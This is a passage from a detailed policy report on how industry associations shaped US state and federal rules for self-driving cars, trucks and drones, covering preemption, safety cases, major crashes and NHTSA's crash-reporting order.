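| | Michigan, 2016 | California, from 2018 | Texas, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal driver | The driving system | The person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, whoever engages the system | The owner of the driving system |
| Person aboard | Not required | Not required with the right permit | Not required |
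| Permission | Self-certification and notice | Separate permits for testing and deployment | None |
| Who may operate | Carmakers and firms that meet extra conditions | Any company that gets a permit | Any company |
| Liability | Fleet operator, when the system is at fault | Ordinary law, with $5 million of cover | Ordinary law |

All three states allow empty cars, but they differ mainly in what the state can do before and after something goes wrong. California can withhold a permit or take it away, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. Texas at first required no permit. In 2025 it passed a law requiring companies to get authorisation from its DMV before they operate commercially with nobody aboard, and the requirement took effect in 2026. The application still rests largely on the company's own statements, for example that the vehicle can obey traffic law and come to a safe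 stop if its system fails. But the DMV can now suspend or restrict an operator, which brings Texas somewhat closer to California.

According to MultiState, most states that have authorised these vehicles are in between, with a permit system based on California's but less oversight. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues point out in *The Future of AI Is in the States* (2023) that differences between states raise a company's costs but also give it leverage, because states compete for its business. Companies do seem to have this leverage, since Padilla and Ferguson both mentioned jobs. But it has limits, because California kept its permits and still hosts much of the industry.

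### Shutting out the cities

By 2015, Tennessee had barred its local governments from banning vehicles for having self-driving technology (Gosselin, 2015). Michigan prohibited local fees and regulations on driverless ride services until the end of 2022. The Michigan Municipal League, which represents the cities that lost this power, was among the supporters of that legislative package. In Texas, a 2017 bill and the law enacted that year both made state law the exclusive authority over automated vehicles. MultiState counted 14 states that displace local rules in this way, and a federal bill drafted in 2026 would bar both states and cities from regulating many of these vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

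California reached a similar result by putting state agencies in charge of permits. In August 2023 San Francisco officials objected to letting robotaxis charge for rides at all hours throughout the city, citing cars that had blocked fire crews. The state's utilities commission approved the expansion by three votes to one.

Operators gain from such clauses, because a single city could otherwise close the middle of a service area. That does not prove that operators drafted the clauses. State legislatures often override cities on other subjects, and there is a reasonable case for a single rule when a car can cross a dozen city limits in an hour.

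### Driverless trucks and the Teamsters

California's 2018 rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The main organised opposition to self-driving trucks has come from the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, who could lose their jobs and have to share the road with the new vehicles. The union has mostly sought a clause requiring a trained human aboard.

California's legislature passed such a bill by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Governor Jared Polis vetoed another in Colorado in 2025. AVIA, the coalition's successor, had opposed the California bills. Its influence on Newsom is uncertain because his own economic development office had also opposed the 2023 bill, warning that companies would leave. In Kentucky, Governor Andy Beshear sided with the union and vetoed the self-driving bill in 2024,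 but the legislature overrode him. The law did require a human in the heaviest trucks until mid-2026.

Newsom justified his 2023 veto by saying the DMV already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. The DMV then wrote rules that let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026 to have the rules repealed. Within days the DMV issued the first testing permits, to the truck companies Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). The dispute could pass to the next governor, who takes office in January 2027 (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the suit obstructionist in *Teamsters built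 union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026).

The union got its text through two legislatures but could not get a governor to sign it, the reverse of the coalition's record in 2017. To block the text, the industry needed only the governor in each state to agree with it.

### Which drafting is on the record

The best-documented drafting was by individual companies. Google's lobbyist presented the Nevada bill in public, and the head of the DMV described Google's effect on the rules. Legislators named GM's lobbyists as the source of their bills, and Gardner Web's *Pending State Laws on Self-Driving Cars Could Block Non-Carmakers* reported that GM was involved in the original Michigan draft. The Self-Driving Coalition was formed in 2016, after several states already had laws. Its clearest recorded effect is the wording that Georgia removed.

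For other states, the evidence is mostly that their bills resemble laws elsewhere, which can be misleading. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3475*, a 2017 bill that did not become law, treated passengers as consenting to data collection and protected manufacturers from liability for other people's modifications. Michigan law has both clauses. But Lange and colleagues also cite a Nevada statute for the liability protection, so the Texas drafters could have taken that clause from either state, or from a lobbyist for another company.

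Shared definitions are even weaker evidence. Texas and Michigan both define the driving task to include "responding to events" and to exclude the choice of "destinations or waypoints". Those phrases come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. Carmakers' engineers help write SAE's standards, so industry wording can reach a statute without any lobbyist asking for it.

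Researchers have traced copied text more carefully in other fields. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) traces state laws on insurance payments for telemedicine to the American Telemedicine Association's model wording. It cites a finding that 41% of the states with such laws for private insurers used the same undefined phrase. This is good evidence of copying, because drafters working separately would be unlikely to choose the same undefined phrase.

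*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) is the closest study of self-driving laws, but it examines why one state follows another. Using comparisons of pairs of states and interviews, it finds substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organisations and private firms. That fits the record in California, where Padilla used Nevada's law to persuade his colleagues. This learning also makes the origin of any one clause harder to establish, because a company that wrote the first state's law would not need to lobby the next state for the same words to appear there.

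## The push for one federal rule for self-driving vehicles

While companies lobbied the states one at a time, their associations asked Congress for one national rule. The associations have offered much the same exchange since the Self-Driving Coalition formed in 2016. Companies would accept a federal duty to document that their vehicles are safe. In return, Congress would preempt many state rules and let companies sell more vehicles that do not meet existing federal standards. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject since the Congress that began in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). No bill making this exchange had become law by mid-November 2026.

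### What federal law already requires

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. NHTSA tests some vehicles after they go on sale, and it can order a recall for a safety defect even if a vehicle meets every standard.

None of the standards tests how well software drives. NHTSA has therefore acknowledged that manufacturers may already put self-driving vehicles on public roads if the vehicles meet existing standards and the companies follow state law. Waymo built its robotaxi service on ordinary car models that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so it needed no federal exemption.

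A company that wants to leave out the brake pedal or the mirrors does need an exemption from NHTSA, which can grant one for two years at a time and for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. The agency has granted few exemptions. The delivery company Nuro received one in 2020 for a small vehicle with no seats, and Techdirt reported that Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, won approval in the summer of 2026.

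Federal law already preempts a state standard for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But NHTSA has no standard for driving software, so this clause does little to stop a state from writing one. The associations asked Congress to displace the state rules without waiting for NHTSA to write a standard. The main objection ever since has been that state rules would disappear before any federal ones replaced them.

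### Three bills compared

The table compares the SELF DRIVE Act that the House passed in September 2017, the AV START Act that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a month later, and the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). For the 2026 bill, it uses the introduced version, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

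| | SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | AV START Act, 2017 | SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | All except commercial trucks and buses | Up to 10,000 pounds | Any motor vehicle |
| State rules displaced | Rules on design, construction or performance | The same, but only on subjects in the safety report | Bans on making or selling a vehicle that has a safety case; crash-reporting rules |
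| Exempt vehicles per maker in successive years | 25,000, then 50,000, then 100,000 | 15,000, then 40,000, then 80,000 | 2,500 (no change) |
| Safety document | Safety assessment, sent to NHTSA | Safety evaluation report, sent to NHTSA | Safety case, which NHTSA sees if it asks |
| Data | All known crashes of exempted vehicles | Report explains how the vehicle records crashes | Serious crashes, plus mileage for about five years |
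| Common law suits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2017 House bill had almost no organised opposition in Congress. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 54 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on a voice vote. It left out heavy trucks, which removed the Teamsters' main objection. Over its first three years, the bill would have let each maker sell up to 175,000 exempt vehicles, compared with 7,500 under existing law.

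The Senate bill never reached a floor vote. In March 2018 five Democratic senators objected that it would displace state safety rules indefinitely, even if NHTSA never wrote any of its own. Days later the Uber test car killed the pedestrian in Tempe. Associations of governors, state legislators and cities had also complained that "performance" could mean almost anything a vehicle does on the road, including things traffic law governs. The trial lawyers' association wanted the bill to stop companies from using arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In December 2018 the sponsors tried and failed to attach the bill to a spending package.

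The 2026 bill leaves the cap on exempt vehicles at 2,500, but companies would need fewer exemptions. Federal standards could not require controls that serve only a human driver in a driverless vehicle whose occupants can order it to stop safely and then get out. A company could build any number of such cars without pedals. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that a separate draft by the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would have raised the cap to 90,000.

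The preemption clause is also narrower than the one in the 2017 House bill. It covers state laws that prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from making, selling, importing or introducing into commerce a vehicle that has a safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspections, insurance and congestion. Sidley expected the clause to override much existing state regulation, but noted that states might still regulate vehicles already in use, for example by revoking a licence to operate. On that reading, much of California's permit system could survive. But robotaxi companies mostly run their own cars instead of selling them, so they could argue that refusing a permit is a partial ban on introducing the cars into commerce. Courts would have to decide, probably after years of dispute between companies and states.

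All three bills preserve common law suits, but they do not protect them equally. The 2026 bill says that having a safety case does not exempt a company from liability. Existing law has a similar clause about federal standards, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag (*Geier v. American Honda*) because the claim conflicted with the choice the federal standard gave carmakers. The 2017 House bill also said that nothing in the section should be read to preempt common law claims, but the 2026 bill does not. Nor does the 2026 bill mention arbitration, which matters for robotaxi passengers because they usually accept the company's terms in an app. A pedestrian would not have accepted those terms and could sue in the ordinary way.

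### AVIA's requests and the 2026 bill

AVIA, the Self-Driving Coalition's successor, published a federal policy framework, *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles*, on 7 January 2025. AVIA's chief executive, Jeff Farrah, summarised it in RealClearPolicy's *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), arguing that states had taken the lead because the federal government had stalled. The table compares the framework's main requests, as listed in Morgan Lewis' *AVIA Publishes Federal Policy Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), with the bill introduced 13 months later.

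| AVIA's request | 2026 bill |
|---|---|
| A NHTSA standard requiring a safety case | Yes, by 30 September 2027 |
| Competency tests, with makers certifying their own results | A list of competencies, but no tests |
| A national crash database open to state agencies | Yes |
| Crash reports within 120 hours | Within 30 days, or later if the maker hears late |
| No rule requiring manual controls in driverless vehicles | Yes, if occupants can stop the vehicle and get out |
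| Permission to disable manual controls while the software drives | Yes |
| Testing exemption for every developer, not only established carmakers | Yes, and NHTSA could allow limited paid service |
| Cybersecurity plan | Yes |
| Privacy plan | No |
| More money for NHTSA | No |

The cap is not on this list, although AVIA (2023) had put reform of the exemption process first among its requests to Congress. By 2025 it was asking for changes that would make most exemptions unnecessary, and the bill took the same approach.

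The bill is more lenient than AVIA's proposals in three places. It lists competencies where AVIA had proposed tests. It omits AVIA's proposed requirement that companies write a privacy plan. It would allow at least thirty days to report a crash, while AVIA had asked for five. Either the drafters or someone else they consulted wanted weaker rules than the industry's main association had publicly proposed. The bill would also forbid states to require their own reports on the same crashes, a ban that Morgan Lewis does not list among AVIA's requests.

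In *Hit the Road, Mac*, his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Farrah (2026) said the bill had incorporated many of AVIA's priorities. Unlike AUVSI's "word-for-word" slide about the 2012 drone provisions, this claim is easy to check, because AVIA's request and the bill are both public. The request came first, and the texts match closely. In 2025 AVIA wanted the safety case to describe the system's hardware and software, its sensors' capabilities, and its integration into the vehicle. The first item in the bill's list covers all three in that order.

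Sources other than AVIA are harder to rule out. NHTSA had sought comment on a safety framework for driving systems in 2020, AVIA said it was building on that work, and developers already used safety cases. Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. AVIA's request for a written policy on cyberattacks, "unauthorized intrusions" and false vehicle commands nearly matches a clause in the 2026 bill, but the House's 2017 bill already contained almost the same words, so AVIA was at least partly asking Congress to reuse its own earlier text. AVIA therefore seems likely to have influenced the details of the safety case and the treatment of manual controls, but to have had less influence on the general idea of a federal framework.

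### A broader coalition

On 17 November 2025 AVIA and its allies launched a coalition called United for Autonomy, according to *Autonomous players unite* (2025) in the truckers' magazine Land Line. It started with 28 member organisations, according to *New coalition eager to support development of autonomous vehicle framework* (2025) in Trucks, Parts, Service. Its members include the American Trucking Associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had not always agreed with the technology companies. AUVSI, the drone association, signed the coalition's letter on the 2026 bill.

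The coalition also includes the National Federation of the Blind, the American Council of the Blind and the United Spinal Association. These groups have their own reason to want driverless cars, because many of their members cannot drive. In its framework, AVIA backed a separate bill that would stop states from barring blind and disabled people from riding in the vehicles. H.R. 7390 leaves out that protection and gives disabled people no specific right, but the disability groups supported it and would benefit if it brought the service to more places. In its letter, United for Autonomy still expected "appropriate revisions" and looked forward to working with Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, who wrote the draft.

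### The 12–11 vote

Dingell had worked with Latta on earlier versions, and the two released the new draft together in January 2026. At a hearing that month, she said some stakeholders were still concerned. Latta introduced the bill on 5 February as its only sponsor. On 10 February, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, with Dingell voting no. Smart Cities Dive attributed the vote to the full committee, but according to CongressDocket, the subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee.

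The opponents mainly worried about preemption and data. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wanted more information about unexpected stops, after some Waymo cars blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco. The bill would require companies to report serious crashes and mileage but not stops. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that companies would not routinely have to send their safety cases to NHTSA. The unions also opposed the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

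The industry mostly answered the complaint about preemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules by clarifying what each level of government does. Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that national standards were the best way to support safe deployment. Farrah told the Senate that federal rules would complement the states' work and that NHTSA would keep all its powers to investigate and recall. These arguments are stronger for vehicle design than for operations, because a company can hardly build a different car for every state, but it can follow different rules about where and when the car runs, as taxi firms do.

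Supporters also blamed trial lawyers. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, called the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer vehicles. Lawyers do have a financial interest in crashes, but that does not settle how the law should treat arbitration, and the subcommittee's objections were about other issues.

The bill has not moved since. In May the full committee approved a different bill, Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1. That bill had no major provisions on self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

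### A different bargain for trucks

On 22 May 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which would provide $580 billion for roads, transit and rail over five years. The bill included the first federal framework for self-driving trucks and buses. The alert by Peters and colleagues was mainly about trucks and, despite its title, only the committee had voted on the bill.

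The truck provisions have the same core as the SELF DRIVE Act, a safety case that the manufacturer certifies for itself. Nearly everything around it is more favourable to the industry's opponents:

- A human must be aboard vehicles that carry hazardous materials or mainly carry children.
- Remote drivers need commercial licences and must work in the United States.
- The manufacturer of a driverless truck takes on the duties of a human driver, which makes it easier to sue.
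- An 18-member committee that includes unions and insurers would advise on further rules.
- The bill funds training for drivers and mechanics.

The industry also got much less preemption. Representative Vince Fong of California had introduced the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), which would have displaced state laws requiring a human in driverless trucks, which the Teamsters have sought in California and elsewhere. Fong's office described the committee's bill as setting a federal framework over such laws. But in *The BUILD America 250 Act*, Sidley found only a small change to an existing procedure that lets the Department of Transportation rule that a state's truck safety rule is preempted. The department must decide case by case, and it has rarely used this power.

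The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA, 2026) still strongly supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, AVIA praised the performance standard and a clause that lets a stopped truck use warning lights on its cab, since a driverless truck cannot put out warning triangles. It did not mention preemption. AVIA had asked for both the lights and a rule that trucks need no driver. The Department of Transportation had already granted a temporary waiver for the lights.

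A bill may be able to pass if it gives unions and injured people something and takes less from the states, but the two votes are weak evidence of this. Most members were voting on $580 billion for roads and transit, and few would have rejected that money over the truck provisions.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Congress extended the existing transport law until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). Then the Democrats won the House. Transport reform groups asked them to drop the bill, partly out of concern that it would speed up the use of untested self-driving vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chairman, replied that he would not start from scratch. But any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 has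 to be introduced again.

### What the Department of Transportation did without Congress

The Department of Transportation has meanwhile given companies several things they wanted from Congress. In April 2025 it announced that it was opening a faster exemption programme, previously only for imported vehicles, to vehicles built in the United States. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would keep the braking performance requirements and look at the rules on mirrors, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

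If NHTSA finishes this work, the industry will have less to gain from the exchange it has offered Congress since 2016. Companies would no longer need a higher cap to build cars without pedals, and preemption would be the main remaining benefit that only Congress can fully provide. But a later administration could reverse the rules, so the associations still have reason to want a statute.

NHTSA has kept some constraints in the meantime. Tesla deployed its Cybercab, which has no pedals or steering wheel, in Austin without going through the exemption process Zoox had used, and by September 2026 the agency was investigating.

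On 3 September 2026 the department published a national strategy for automated vehicles. *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists four aims: safety, regulatory certainty, innovation and corridors that work across state lines. The department promised the first safety standards for the competency of automated vehicles. Morrison had said in July that NHTSA would first ask the public and the industry which competencies to include, then develop tests to measure them, and aim to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029. Both AVIA's framework and this plan include tests, which the 2026 bill left out.

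### Who checks the safety case

The 2026 bill would bar companies from selling a self-driving vehicle without a safety case. The safety case would have to describe the system, the conditions it is designed for, the hazards the company analysed, and how the vehicle detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. Each software version would need a safety case, and NHTSA could fine a company that had none.

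The company would write the safety case, choose the criteria for passing and decide that the vehicle had passed. Nobody else would have to read it. NHTSA could ask for it, but the agency can already demand records from manufacturers. In late 2024, NHTSA (2024) proposed a voluntary programme in which applicants would obtain independent assessments of their safety processes. The bill would require a safety case but no independent assessment. It is also weaker in this respect than the 2017 bills, which would have required companies to send their safety reports to NHTSA, though they would not have let the agency delay sales while it read them.

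Farrah told the Senate that the energy, aviation and defence industries already use safety cases. The best-known example in energy works quite differently, because an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

NHTSA might also struggle to challenge a bad safety case. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can know whether it complies. Sidley pointed out that the bill's competencies depend on words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", on which reasonable people can differ. The clause that requires companies to explain how they meet the competencies also cites the wrong paragraph, which is about a report that the department must send to Congress. Drafters could easily correct the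 citation, but the vague terms would be much harder to fix.

The truck bill sets a clearer test, because the manufacturer must conclude that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Nobody can yet show this from deaths alone. Farrah's testimony gives 5,969 deaths in crashes involving large trucks in 2022. Large trucks drive about 330 billion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has had no deaths at all, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3 divided by the miles driven. To get below the human rate, the fleet would need:

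3 ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 170 million miles without a death

AVIA's members had driven 360 million autonomous miles by May 2026, but that total combines many companies, both robotaxis and trucks, and many software versions. A truck maker's safety case would therefore have to rely on simulation, less serious crashes and engineering argument. This evidence is legitimate but leaves more room for judgement, so it is more important that someone outside the company reviews it.

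There are reasons not to require approval in advance. NHTSA does not approve ordinary cars either, and it has no agreed criteria for approving driving software. Requiring officials to approve every software update could delay fixes for known faults. A written case has some value even if nobody reads it at first, because engineers have to state their assumptions, and after a crash NHTSA and an injured person's lawyer could use it to find out what the company knew.

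The record so far suggests that enforcement after the fact does more for safety than safety cases do. In 2023, Waymo published its own method for building a safety case. Its cars later failed repeatedly to stop for school buses and drove through construction zones at speed. The company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its service on freeways. The 2026 bill's safety case requirement would have made Waymo explain how its cars handled school buses, but probably would not have made anyone test the explanation.

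The document would have its strongest legal effect on the states, which could no longer ban a vehicle once the company had developed a safety case that met the bill's requirements. The bill does not require NHTSA to first confirm that the case is adequate, so a state that doubted it would have to persuade a court. A modest change, delaying preemption until the company had filed the case with NHTSA and an independent assessor had reviewed it, would address much of this problem.

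## What crashes and crash reports did to the associations' demands

Within days, a serious accident can change what an association can get from officials. Agencies also tend to respond by requiring reports of later accidents, because they can often do so without a new law. Since 2021, the carmakers' and technology associations have spent much of their effort on the details of one such requirement.

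### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road.

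The crash probably strengthened existing Senate opposition to the AV START Act, which Uber's association, the Self-Driving Coalition, supported. Arizona kept its permissive rules for every company except Uber. Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving unit to the truck company Aurora two years later.

In 2019 the Board mainly blamed the employee, but also Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each one. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act would make a similar document compulsory but would not require NHTSA to evaluate it.

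### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Less than two months before the crash, California had approved the expansion of paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco, and AVIA, of which Cruise was a member, was asking Congress for national rules. The day after the crash, Cruise staff played a video of it to officials but did not tell them about the dragging, and the company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped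 driverless service nationwide.

In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. These are small sums for General Motors, which stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Losing its California permit, which the DMV already had the power to suspend, did Cruise far more damage than the fines. A 2024 California law lets police issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks traffic law, starting in July 2026.

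AVIA responded mostly with a set of voluntary principles. These commit members to disclose crash information "as required by law" and to cooperate fully with formal investigations (Farrah, 2025, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). The first commitment adds nothing to what Cruise already had to do.

### Los Angeles, January 2025

On 9 January 2025 a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft that Quebec had supplied to Los Angeles, leaving a hole of roughly three inches by six in the wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for several days while the Palisades fire burned. The drone's operator had launched it from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire, flown it about a mile and a half and lost sight of it. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and agreed to pay $65,169.

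News reports identified the drone as a DJI Mini, a series that DJI designs to weigh just under the 250-gram registration limit. The drone was probably exempt or very close to it, but its exact weight is uncertain because a larger battery takes some models over the limit.

The exemption did not cause the collision, because the FAA had closed the airspace to drones of every weight and hobbyists may not fly a drone of any weight out of sight. The case also does not supply the collision data that the 2015 registration task force lacked. The FAA cannot infer from a single hole in the wing of a large, sturdy aircraft what a 249-gram drone would do to a helicopter's tail rotor.

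Of the three accidents, this one had the least effect on the rules. The FAA's next major drone proposal, seven months later, kept the 250-gram limit. No federal rule had ever required the software locks that stopped DJI's American customers from flying in restricted areas, and within days of the collision DJI replaced them with warnings, as it had in Europe the year before.

### The crash-reporting order

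Federal law lets NHTSA order any company to file reports, so it did not need to propose a rule first. In June 2021 it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order came three years after the Tempe crash, under a new administration and after several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, but no single crash led to it. Until then, the agency had learned of such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to contact it, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

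The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under set conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so handing back control at the last moment does not exempt a company from reporting. The duty to report begins when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from an unverified complaint, a news story or a lawsuit.

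These are the current duties, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026):

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some minor damage | No report |

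In 2021 companies had to report every crash in the first two rows within one day, for both kinds of system, and send an update after ten days. They also had to report all other crashes of automated driving systems, however minor.

### What the associations asked for and got

The associations had no part in writing NHTSA's incident-reporting order, unlike the drone rules that began in FAA committees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *C_TEC Comment Letter on Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that NHTSA had consulted nobody. But because the order collects information from companies, the White House budget office, which includes OIRA, has to approve it every few years after public comment. That gave the associations a regular chance to ask for changes.

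The carmakers' main request had a precedent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021) pointed out that in 2015 NHTSA had demanded reports of ruptured air bag inflators within one day, then extended the deadline to five days after companies objected. The table compares the two associations' 2021 requests with the amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Request in 2021 | Association | 2025 amendment |
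|---|---|---|
| First report in five days, not one | Alliance | Yes |
| First report on the tenth business day | Chamber | No |
| No ten-day update | Alliance | Yes |
| One report per crash, not one from each company involved | Alliance | Yes, unless another company has different information |
| Report crashes of automated driving systems only if serious | Alliance | Partly. Damage up to $1,000 is exempt if another vehicle hit the car |
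| No monthly "nothing to report" filing for firms not yet on public roads | Alliance | Yes, and for every other firm |
| Don't count weekends and holidays | Both | No, for the five-day reports |
| Ignore news stories that nobody has sent to the company | Both | No |
| Exclude crashes that someone only alleges | Chamber | No |

NHTSA made concessions on deadlines and paperwork but kept the broad definitions of "crash" and "notice", which determine whether it hears about an incident.

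The associations' influence on the deadline is fairly well documented. They asked for the change before NHTSA made it, and the text matches their request. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* cites comments that one-day reports forced companies to keep staff available at weekends. NHTSA also had its own reason, because its investigators often did not follow up for several days and companies usually called about the worst crashes anyway. A change of administration can't fully explain the result, because the Biden administration's 2023 version had already adopted some of the industry's requests, according to Ballard Spahr (2023), and allowed five days where the only trigger was an air bag or a towed vehicle. AVIA's January 2025 framework had also asked for five days.

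The new administration kept the crash-reporting programme, although one of President Trump's transition teams had recommended ending it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025). Consumer Reports welcomed the decision but complained that the amendment did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

### Carmakers against robotaxi companies

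The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked for more when the approval came up for renewal. It objected to continuing the order in its current form and wanted NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. It also asked for an end to reports of minor damage, a window of five seconds instead of thirty, and a deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused all these requests in May.

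The Alliance presented its request for a five-second window as harmonisation with Europe, but the rule it cited weakened its case. UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance and requires manufacturers to report on those systems, which the Alliance wanted NHTSA to exempt. The regulation also requires manufacturers to notify authorities "as soon as practical".

AVIA, by contrast, used its policy framework to call for the national crash database. In June 2025 Farrah told Congress that the database should cover only crashes above a minimum level of damage and should strictly protect confidential information. AVIA's members need the public to trust driverless cars, and a record of few crashes helps them. But carmakers sell Level 2 systems in millions of cars and would have to monitor those cars for crashes. Ford and General Motors belong to both associations, so their dues supported both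 positions.

Smaller companies also disagreed with the Chamber, which had argued that the order would hurt startups most. Comments to NHTSA suggested that because small firms watch their fleets closely, they needed less time per report than large manufacturers.

The Alliance's complaint about cost has some merit, though the sums are modest. NHTSA estimates that reporting takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, or about $2.4 million, assuming two hours per report. The Alliance said in 2021 that a first report took about eight hours. If every report took that long, the total would be about $9.7 million a year, or $88,000 for each of roughly 110 companies. This leaves out the work of checking crashes that turn out not to need a report, which the Alliance now considers the larger burden. Carmakers received about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year between 2018 and 2022, and many more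 cars now have Level 2 systems.

Early numbers suggest that NHTSA overestimated how many crash reports it would receive, although the Alliance had also argued that its estimates were too low. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 787 Level 2 crashes and 517 involving automated driving systems. At that pace it would receive about 1,440 and 950 a year, well below its estimates of 3,704 and 5,425, though the estimates allow for growth.

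### What the reports can show about safety

Critics of the industry soon began using the crash data. In July 2023, the American Public Health Association and 21 other signatories wrote to a House subcommittee to oppose new self-driving bills (APHA, 2023). They cited 281 crashes involving automated driving systems, 916 involving Level 2 systems, and 21 fatal crashes, from less than two years of reports. These totals show that the technology fails on real roads, but not how often, because companies don't have to report mileage under the order. More than three-quarters of the crashes involved Level 2 systems, which assist a human driver and are a different product from the driverless cars that the bills were mainly about.

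The carmakers had anticipated this. Shortly before the first data appeared, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sent out a memo, *Dig Deeper* (2022), to prepare readers for the figures. Its *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* warned against broad generalisations without context. NHTSA agrees that the programme is not meant for comparing companies. One reason is that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically learns of, and so reports, more crashes than one whose vehicles don't.

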